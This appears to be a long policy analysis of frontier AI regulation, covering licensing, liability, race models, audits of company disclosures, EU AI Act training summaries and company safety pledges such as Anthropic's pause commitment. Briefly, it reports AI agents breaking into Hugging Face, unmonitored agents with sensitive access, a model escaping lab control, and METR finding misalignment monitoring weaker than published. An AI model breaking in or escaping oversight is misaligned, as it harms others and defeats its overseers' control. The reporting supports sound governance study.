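The two objections also partly weaken each other, because a license that rivals can ignore does little to protect incumbents. Licensing would work badly if honest small firms stayed out of the market and reckless ones went ahead anyway.

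### Regulating uses, or regulating the developer

People who would rather regulate uses of AI than models argue that danger depends on context. Anderljung and colleagues concede much of this, since the same copywriting skill can produce a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign, and a developer cannot foresee which it will be used for. Rules on uses leave developers free to experiment, and they can cover conduct that rules on models would miss, such as a company using its own model to trade on financial markets.

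Regulators cannot supervise how criminals and hostile governments use AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that legislators writing rules on uses would have to predict the uses of a technology whose uses surprise even experts, and that any such rule would write today's assumptions about how to do a job into law. Rules on uses seem well suited to lending or hiring, where the institutions and harms are familiar, but they are a poor defense against someone building a weapon.

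Ball and Ramakrishnan's best argument for regulating large developers as organizations is that some serious risks don't come from any one model. A foreign government could steal a training method, an employee could sabotage safety systems, or a company could quietly abolish an internal check. Two models could also be dangerous only in combination, if one is a capable agent that can provide little information about pathogens and the other is a weaker model that can provide a lot.

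Regulating the developer also avoids the first problem Carpenter and Ezell list, because officials would not have to decide what counts as a new model. The company would report at fixed intervals and before any decision likely to add a substantial new ability, whatever it called the product.

A developer might try to evade the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice among so few firms. They concede that their approach would work less well if dangerous abilities spread to many small developers. In that case they would spend heavily on making critical infrastructure harder to attack, because they think strict limits on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty.

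This approach is compatible with licensing. As an example of strict regulation, Ball and Ramakrishnan mention nuclear power, which has site licenses and continuous inspection. Licensing the whole company would solve the problem of defining the product, but inspectors would still lack good tests for catastrophic risk.

### Licenses and the US Constitution

In the United States, a licensing law would also have to survive in court. Mark and Scher (2025), who favor restricting dangerous models, argue in *Governing AI R&D* that a carefully drafted law could.

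The first issue is whether a model counts as speech under the First Amendment. In the 1990s, courts considered whether the government could require Daniel Bernstein to get a license before publishing his encryption program. They gave some protection to code that people read, but an appeals court declined to extend that protection to code that only machines read. Mark and Scher infer that training algorithms are probably protected and model weights probably are not, because people don't use billions of parameters to express ideas to each other. They expect courts to treat text that people produce with a model as those people's own protected speech. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these points.

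If the First Amendment applies, a license is a prior restraint because a speaker needs official permission before speaking. Courts accept administrative licensing systems that have clear standards, prompt decisions, and access to a judge, and that require the government to justify a refusal. A developer that complies with an informal request from officials has no decision to appeal.

The government's burden also depends on what the safety tests examine. If a court considers them content-neutral, the law needs only a substantial relation to an important public interest. A rule against giving bioweapon instructions looks more like content regulation, and the government would have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a standard few laws meet. Mark and Scher point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court, without requiring proof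 of an imminent attack, upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in conflict resolution.

Critics could respond that training a model to refuse some requests can change its political leanings, so compulsory tests might accidentally censor lawful speech. Mark and Scher answer that the tests target dangerous conduct. They add that a better understanding of training could limit such side effects, but this depends on future research.

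They see administrative law as the larger obstacle. Congress would have to give an agency new authority, perhaps through a statute like the MONITOR Act, and even then ordinary rulemaking might be too slow for AI.

### Rules beforehand and liability afterward

A government could also let companies release what they like and make them pay for any harm. The economist Steven Shavell compared this approach with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He based the choice on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

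Liability leaves decisions about precautions to the company, which usually knows its own activity best. It works only if the company expects to pay for the harm it causes. But victims may never trace the harm to its source, and a company may owe more than it owns, which *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes. Regulation doesn't depend on lawsuits, but an official who cannot tell risky firms from safe ones will require too much precaution from some and too little from others.

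*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that neither liability nor regulation alone leads to the right level of care, and that either can outperform the other. Using both is generally best, with regulation setting a minimum and liability giving riskier firms a reason to do more. California's vetoed SB 1047, which included both safety plans and damages, came close to this combination.

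For catastrophes, companies' inability to pay for the damage and the difficulty of tracing harm both favor rules set in advance. It is less clear whether companies' knowledge of the risks favors liability instead. Shavell's model assumes that companies understand their own risks and respond to expected costs. If dangerous abilities surprise the developer too, it has less of an information advantage over the regulator, and a rule may be useful mainly because it makes someone test for those abilities.

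### An invented example

In an invented example, a firm can release a model immediately or test it first. Testing takes money and time, but it reduces the chance of an accident that would do 1,000 units of harm.

| | Release immediately | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 100 | 80 |
| Chance of the accident | 5% | 1% |
| Expected harm | 50 | 10 |
| Gain to society | 50 | 70 |
| Gain to a firm that bears a tenth of the harm | 95 | 79 |

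If the firm bears only a tenth of the harm, it is better off by 16 if it doesn't test, even though testing would make society better off by 20. The firm might bear so little because it could pay no more than 100 of a 1,000 judgment. Liability alone would persuade it to test only if it bore more than half of the harm.

A fine could close the gap. If officials catch one untested release in five, the fine must exceed 80, because a one-in-five chance of paying 80 costs the firm 16 on average. If each unit is $1 million, the fine must exceed $80 million. The highest penalty in California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would exceed $80 million for a company with turnover above about $2.7 billion.

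A voluntary commitment has to meet the same test. If outsiders discover one broken promise in five, a firm will keep its promise only if discovery would cost it more than 80 in lost customers, staff or goodwill, as it might for some companies.

A license that ensures testing gives society 70 minus any loss from extra delay, so it is better than untested release if that loss is less than 20. An adequate fine gives society the full 70 because it adds no delay. In this example, a license is therefore better only where officials cannot detect violations often enough or make the fine large enough.

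These results assume a regulator who makes no mistakes. If the regulator accepts a faulty test in one case out of four, and so approves a model that still has a 5% chance of causing the accident, average expected harm rises from 10 to 20, and the license is worth having only if the loss from delay is less than 10. If the regulator makes this mistake half the time, the license does no better than untested release, even with no delay. Society also loses the 70 that a tested model would have brought each time the regulator wrongly refuses one, so turning away more than two good models in seven would cancel the license's whole benefit.

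### Races between developers

Competition makes skipping tests more attractive, because a careful firm may lose the market to a faster one. *To regulate or not* (2019) introduced a model of this race, and *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) used it to compare voluntary commitments with punishment.

Two developers work toward a large prize over many steps. At each step, a safe developer pays for precautions, while an unsafe one skips them and moves faster. Whoever finishes first takes the prize, and they share it if they tie. But an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything. The simulation has 100 developers, who tend to copy whichever strategy earns more and occasionally try another.

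In one case of the model, skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast. If everyone skips them, prizes arrive 1.5 times as often, so by the model's measure the group gains if the chance of losing the prize to a disaster is below 33%. Above 78%, developers learn to be safe without any rule. Between those thresholds, all would do better if all were careful, but carelessness spreads because an unsafe developer beats a safe one to the whole prize.

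Han and colleagues first let safe developers punish every unsafe rival by slowing it down. When punishment burdened the punisher little and slowed the rival a lot, it also suppressed much of the risk-taking below 33%, which the paper calls over-regulation. When punishment was less efficient, a lot of harmful risk-taking survived in the middle range. They then let pairs of developers agree to be safe and punished only those who broke the agreement. This worked better in both ranges and made little difference above 78%. The developers who did the punishing also stopped taking precautions when a rival refused to agree, so refusing gave the rival no advantage over them. Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing, though smaller penalties reduced unsafe behavior less in the middle range.

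Signing is voluntary in this model, but companies that sign and then cheat face a penalty, as they would under a contract. The model therefore supports letting companies opt in, but not relying on promises that nobody enforces.

It also assumes that a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. If each disaster cost bystanders ten times the value of the prize, the same arithmetic would move the lower boundary from 33% to about 3%, and most of the "over-regulation" would be sensible caution. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) partly defends this assumption on the grounds that many severe risks may fall first on developers and their immediate users. That is plausible for a model that escapes control inside a laboratory, but much less so for one that helps a stranger make a pathogen.

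Licensing would change the race in a way the model does not include. Han and colleagues observe that a vaccine maker earns money only after showing regulators that its product is safe, whereas an AI developer can usually deploy without doing so. If developers had to pass a reliable safety review before earning anything, a developer that finished first with an unsafe system would earn nothing from it.

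*Trust or Check?* (2026) points out that earlier models treated a user's decision to trust an AI system as a single event. In its own model, users and developers interact repeatedly, and users decide whether to check what they get. The paper warns that incentives can lead companies to shift more and more risk onto users.

### What surveys of experts add

Models like these need probabilities that nobody has measured, and one way to estimate them is to ask experts. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk and colleagues (2024) asked 76 specialists how effective and feasible 27 safety measures would be. Three measures won more than 60% agreement in all four risk areas surveyed: sharing reports of safety incidents and security problems, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. A license, a legal duty or a pledge could include any of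 them, so the survey is not evidence for one approach over the others.

In a newer survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records how large the effects would be. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. With safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%. That is a large predicted benefit, but part of it comes from regulating DNA suppliers.

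Anderljung and colleagues cite a January 2022 poll of Americans in which 52% supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does for drugs, and a later poll in which 70% did. These polls measure public support for advance approval and are little evidence of how well it would work.

The expert estimates are more relevant, but they concern events with almost no track record, so nobody can check how accurate such experts usually are. An estimate could be off by two percentage points without anyone being able to tell, and an error that small could change whether testing is worthwhile. In the invented example, testing benefits society only if it brings the chance of an accident below 3%. Society gains 50 without testing, 60 if testing brings the chance to 2%, and 40 if testing brings it only to 4%.

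## Audits of what companies publish under pledges and under law

Anyone can check whether a company has published what it promised to, while experts' forecasts of an AI-assisted epidemic can't yet be checked. Several teams have scored company documents against lists of requirements. Most of this work covers voluntary commitments, because those came first.

### The White House pledge

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that signed the Biden administration's commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and checked them against documents that each company had published itself by the end of 2024, excluding news reports and leaks. A company got the point for an item only if its documents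 showed that it had done what the item described, so it got no points for work it had not disclosed.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%.

| Commitment | Average | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images | 92% | Companies that make neither still got the points |
| Report on capabilities and risks | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities |
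| Research societal risks | 55% | Two companies got the point for empowering safety teams |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing with government |
| Attack their own models to find flaws | 35% | OpenAI and Anthropic scored 100% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | None got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
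| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 67% |

The high score for marking AI-made content is partly an artifact, but the eight companies that make audio or images still averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other commitment. The score for protecting weights has two values because the paper gives Palantir zero in its text and full marks in its score sheet, but it is the lowest score either way. A company may have good security reasons for not describing its defenses, so a low score doesn't mean its weights are easy to steal. But at least one company documented each of the three items, so the others could probably say more than they do.

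The first seven signatories scored 69% on average, and the next eight scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the study cannot show that the pledge changed any company's behavior.

### How a company wins or loses a point

The seventh commitment includes a promise to empower "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products. Wang and colleagues gave a company the point if it named such a team and published something indicating that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Google and Inflection passed. Their documents described safety assessments before a model's launch and teams free to use a full range of tools against malicious actors. The other 14 companies, including OpenAI, failed.

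The scorer has to use judgment at almost every step here. The pledge does not define "empower", and the rubric lets the scorer decide what counts as adequate. A company with a 500-person safety team would get no point if it published only the team's name, while a company with a five-person team would get the point if it described their powers well. One point is worth about three percentage points of the overall score. With this point, OpenAI would have scored 87% overall instead of 83%, and 100% instead of 75% on the seventh commitment.

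Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and item and agreed on 76%. If each awarded the point in about 53% of cases, they would have agreed about half the time by chance. The scoring was clearly better than guesswork, but the team still had to settle 117 disagreements by discussion, so a gap of a few points between two companies means very little.

Some companies read their promises more generously than the researchers did. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers counted that as public reporting and wanted evidence of sharing beyond it. Salesforce cited its rewards program for people who find security flaws, but did not specify that it covered its AI systems. The researchers seem to have been fair in denying both companies credit, though the pledge is vague enough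 that neither company was obviously wrong.

### Safety frameworks and company report cards

The Seoul commitments mainly asked companies for a safety framework. By 2025, 12 companies had published one, and six others had promised to but had not. Reviewers scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether the company states the most risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment.

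Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The reviewers deliberately used a standard that other industries have had decades to develop, so the comparison between companies is more useful than the low scores themselves. A company that copied the best existing text on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

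The reviewers scored whether a framework contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was, so a company could earn credit for a danger threshold set too high to catch anything. They also gave less credit for "may" than for "will", which makes sense if the document's purpose is to let outsiders predict what the company will do. The Emirati company G42 came third with 24%. The reviewers disclosed that their organization had helped G42 write its framework, but an independent check of that score would still be useful.

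The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. It organized the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, with indicators ranging from safety benchmarks to whistleblower policies. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

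Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The experts found that companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that several had weakened earlier promises to pause.

Some indicators measure cooperation with the institute, or agreement with a particular view of AI, as much as safety practice. A company can gain from answering the institute's survey and endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. Five of the nine companies answered the survey, and those five took the top five places. Answering may have helped their grades directly, or companies willing to answer may also run better safety programs.

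Rankings also depend on which documents the scorers read. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind on the 65 framework criteria (21% against 20%), but Google DeepMind is well ahead in the index, which also covers research and testing. *ES-Trace* (2026) found a similar effect in an audit of disclosures about ethical matters, such as labor and emissions, for 26 code-writing models. When the researchers followed references from each model's description page to other documents, they found emissions figures missing from the page, and some comparisons between model families changed.

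### Training summaries under the AI Act

Companies can meet most of their duties under the AI Act through confidential documents. The main exception is that providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the training content, using an official template. This requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, a year before the AI Office could enforce it. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

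*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found no public summaries of training content from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Several of these companies had released new models since the duty to publish summaries began. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and Google launched Gemini 3 in November, both with only brief descriptions of the training data, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* suggests that companies were taking advantage of the year without enforcement. Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required, while Mistral did not reply.

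The researchers did find four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft. They scored each on up to 242 questions, giving 0 for an insufficient answer, 0.5 for a partial one and 1 for a sufficient one. Questions they considered important counted for more. The Swiss project Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Its developers accepted the remaining criticisms and said they would address them in their next summary.

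Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model scored 33% and 25%. In response to a question about whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. But Microsoft had not labeled the document as its official summary, so the score may not reflect what the company would submit to a regulator. High scores can also be misleading, because the template requires relatively little information about licensed data. Bria AI scored 87% and 95% for a model that it says it trained only on such data.

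The number of published summaries then rose quickly. By mid-2026, Maynard, who keeps a dataset of the summaries, had counted 11 models from seven providers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. When enforcement began in August, the research group behind the January search had assessed 39 summaries and listed 20 as still missing, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. The group had also found pages from Anthropic and Mistral, partly by accident. A later count in the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* reached 80.

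At least five of the six large companies therefore seem to have gone from no summary to some summary in about seven months, although their duty to publish one had not changed. This is the best evidence here that enforcement matters, but it isn't conclusive, because the companies also had more time to learn the template and the researchers got better at finding the documents. The AI Accountability Lab still complains of vague and incomplete answers in the summaries. The AI Office is pursuing the matter. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24.

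Early compliance with California's separate law on training data looks similar. OpenAI and Anthropic both published disclosures by January 2026, but PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes them as general. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) offers a plausible reason. A detailed account of training data could help copyright holders sue, so a company may prefer the smaller risk of a penalty for saying too little.

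### The Code of Practice and SB 53

Almost no one has yet scored the documents written specifically for these two regimes. For the Code, the nearest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the previous edition of the report card. Its reviewers concluded that company practices fell below the Code's standard, and they criticized the lack of independent oversight and measurable thresholds. The 2026 edition gives reviewers a list of relevant duties under the Code and the three state laws, but only as background for their grades.

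Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) rates SB 53 itself, not the companies, against ten principles for governing frontier AI and finds partial or vague alignment. It argues that the law produces only a "disclosure of intentions" and that the vetoed SB 1047 would have done better on several of the principles.

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the California law. The reviewers who scored the 12 safety frameworks chose the company's older voluntary policy over it because the voluntary policy was more comprehensive. This suggests that companies can publish less to meet a legal minimum than they do voluntarily, though the evidence comes from only one company, the one with the highest score.

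### Mentions of the AI Act on Hugging Face

Most developers are much smaller than Anthropic, and many share their work on Hugging Face. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) collected the public models, datasets and applications created there up to September 2, 2026, a month after the AI Office's power to fine took effect. They searched about 4.2 million repository cards, the pages that describe each item, for the Act's name or number. Two people independently labeled all 2,000 matches and agreed on 95%. They discarded many matches that did not refer to the Act, often because "AIA" is also a code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands.

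Only 1,394 cards actually mentioned the Act, or about one in 3,000. Roughly four in five of those made a claim about compliance or responsibility, usually in a sentence or a short paragraph. Some owners said their model complied and others said compliance was the user's responsibility, but few explained how anyone had complied.

Nine cards included a claim that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One claim relied on a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which the card attributed to the Act. That figure comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, and a model below it can still be subject to duties that depend on how people use it. Users rarely raised such problems with one another. The researchers found 15 discussions in which users alleged violations, and one person had started ten of them.

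The figure of one in 3,000 does not measure compliance, because the Act sets no specific requirements for many of these repositories. For free open-source models without systemic risk, the only documentation it requires is a copyright policy and a training summary. A developer could also comply without naming the Act, or publish the documents elsewhere, as Google and Anthropic did with their training summaries. The finding does show that the law has had little visible effect on the largest platform for sharing models.

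Small developers who want to comply may also get poor advice. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 tools meant to tell developers what the Act requires. Most covered the Act's rules for sorting systems into risk categories, but the tools often left out duties on data governance and cybersecurity. The researchers worry that relying on the tools could lead people to think they comply when they don't.

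### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, an older binding rule, has the same measurement problem. Since July 2023, it has required employers in the city that use automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent bias audit and post a summary of it. In a study published in 2024, Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues organized a check of 391 employers and found audit summaries from only 18, less than 5%.

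The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgment or substantially assists it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. If an employer has not posted an audit, an outsider cannot tell whether it is breaking the law, has concluded that the law does not apply, or uses no such software.

Officials could find out more, but only if they investigate. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had found one case of noncompliance among the 32 companies it reviewed. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

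### Whether legal force goes with fuller disclosure

Voluntary commitments score higher than laws in these audits, but the figures cover very different groups. Companies scored 53% on the White House pledge, while fewer than 5% of employers posted an audit in New York and hardly anyone on Hugging Face mentions the AI Act. Suppose ten large companies each disclose 80% of what is asked, and 990 hobbyists disclose nothing. A pledge that only the ten companies sign would score 80%, and a law that covers everyone would score 0.8%, even though every developer behaves the same way under both.

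The studies also cover different kinds of information. Companies have commercial reasons to describe what their models can do, and all 16 signatories of the White House pledge did so. They have good reasons to keep quiet about their training data, which the AI Act's summary and California's training-data law require them to describe. A fair comparison would need the same companies and the same kind of information, with and without a law.

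The training summaries come closest to showing the effect of enforcement, because the duty stayed the same while fines became a threat. They suggest that a legal duty without enforcement has little effect on large developers, and that enforcement leads them to publish documents, though these may still contain little information. This inference is based on six companies over seven months and could change as the AI Office follows up its first requests.

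Comparisons by home country are weaker evidence. Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, which the institute calls "European dissonance" because the EU leads in AI regulation. But the AI Act applies equally to American companies that sell in Europe, and the institute stopped collecting evidence for the index two months before enforcement began. China's binding rules on content labels and incident reporting seem to help its companies on some indicators. The reviewers attributed Z.ai's grade largely to regulation, but DeepSeek received a failing grade under the same rules.

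Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, faces a similar difficulty in comparing whole regimes. He rated six systems of AI governance, including the AI Act and the voluntary commitments of frontier developers, on qualities such as accountability. The voluntary commitments cover the most capable models in his sample, so if they perform badly, the cause could be their lack of legal force or the difficulty of overseeing such models. Rost says he cannot separate the two with his sample.

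### What published documents leave out

All of these scores can be too low for a company that does careful work but says little about it. The Future of Life Institute, for instance, left out spending on the security of model weights because companies rarely disclose it. The scores can also be too high, since the institute has to assume that official reports are true. Even an honest report can describe a dangerous model, and in the White House study a company earned a point for publishing safety evaluations whether or not its model had done well on them.

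Outside testing could fill part of this gap, but the public often learns little about it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that companies' reports on new models frequently mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give few details about their methods. It cites analyses suggesting that such reporting has worsened over time.

A few evaluators now see material that the public does not. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and had no right to approve the text. Reports like this could show that a score based on a company's published documents is too high or too low. Readers still have to trust METR to some extent, because it removed some of the supporting context without marking every omission.

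## Promises kept, revised and dropped

A company can score well in an audit of its documents even if it has never had to choose between a promise and its commercial interests. Only a few such choices are public. Many of them involve Anthropic, which has promised more than most developers and so has more promises it could break.

### The pause that Anthropic removed

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous ability and the protections each level required. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

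Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The company also argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the careless developers would set the pace, which could lead to "a world that is less safe". Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* quotes this argument from the policy.

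Anthropic may still delay a model, but Mentat objects that this now depends on the company's own leaders deciding that two conditions are both met. According to Time magazine, the conditions are that Anthropic is leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the old promise with a public safety roadmap, regular Risk Reports and outside review.

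The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he asks, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

Anthropic may be right about the consequences. In the race Han and colleagues modeled, a careful developer loses the prize to a careless one. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and a promise to pause is useful only if it holds when rivals are close. The old promise was less absolute than some critics suggest, because from October 2024 the policy let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

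The new Risk Reports have some value, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found them more useful than he had expected. He discusses information from the August 2026 report that companies seldom volunteer, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a production training run that trained a model directly on misaligned behavior.

The policy has kept changing, though. Anthropic lists three further versions by late May, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8, making four revisions in 19 weeks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Anyone checking whether Anthropic kept its promises must first work out which version applied at the time.

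### Late and loosened promises at other developers

OpenAI had made a similar change ten months earlier. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed it to deploy a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In April 2025, OpenAI revised the framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would have to confirm first that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions make the exception narrower than Anthropic's, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

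In July 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. It dissolved the team the following May. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Outsiders could in principle have checked whether OpenAI kept its promise, but the company never published figures showing how much computing power the team received.

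The failure at xAI is harder to blame on competition, because writing a safety framework would have slowed the company far less than pausing a training run. Like the other signatories of the Seoul commitments, xAI had promised to publish a framework by February 2025. That month it published a draft, which covered only future models, and said it planned to release an updated version within three months. The finished framework is dated August 20, more than three months later than planned, and in the meantime xAI had released Grok 4, its most capable model.

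### Restraint that no law required

Companies have also held back when no law required them to. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale because the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They could then repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model.

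No law then in force, including California's SB 53, required this restriction. It probably reduced Anthropic's sales, but it also drew attention to the model's abilities, and a company short of computing capacity might have limited its customers anyway.

It is also unclear how much time the restriction gained. By late June the US government was treating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with similar caution, so the defenders may have had a head start of less than three months. That is long enough to patch a browser, but many hospitals and utilities take longer to update their systems.

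OpenAI has also paused model training, but only after an incident. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said its agents' break-in at Hugging Face forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

No incident prompted Anthropic's next decision to hold back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced on November 30 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work and kept selling its current models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

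Nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it delayed a model for much the same reasons that the promise had covered. A company can still do what it no longer promises to do, but outsiders could not have predicted this delay or demanded it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made this complaint about earlier slowdowns when he told Fortune (2026) that "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" was needed, rather than ad hoc decisions.

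Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors expected the delay to cost the company much.

### Why six weeks may gain two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, used a model to estimate how much the six-week delay would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median of two to three days, or 5–7% of the delay, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

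The main reason is that Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research. Its staff can still improve algorithms, run smaller experiments and give existing models more reinforcement learning. When the large run starts in January, Anthropic can use whatever they have learned since November.

Competition can shorten the delay that a pause achieves, because a leader acting alone cannot delay the first arrival of an ability by more than its lead. Suppose one company would reach a dangerous ability today and its closest rival would reach it in 30 days. If the leader stops completely for 42 days, the rival gets there first and the world gains 30 days. If the rival were 90 days behind, the world would gain all 42. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart",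 and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week pause might be shorter than such a lead, but a two-year pause would be longer.

Anthropic accepts this argument. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes it as saying that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is". Anthropic wants a wider pause to include the other leading developers and a credible way to show that they have slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he didn't consider this a genuine call to slow down.

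As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up while AI took over its research, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. This is plausible because the wait would apply again to each better model that could help build the next, so the delays could add up to more than a single wait.

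These estimates come from a model built by people who favor pausing AI research as soon as possible, and its inputs are very uncertain. The estimates also measure only the delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect its next AI model from theft, the gain in safety could be large even though the model arrives almost on schedule.

### Outside checks that companies agree to

Outsiders can judge a company's restraint better if someone independent sees its internal records. METR has had this access most often, on terms that vary widely.

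METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. If METR is right, the risk will rise as the models become more capable unless the safeguards improve too.

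The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They had read a fuller version than the public one, and examples found only in that version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

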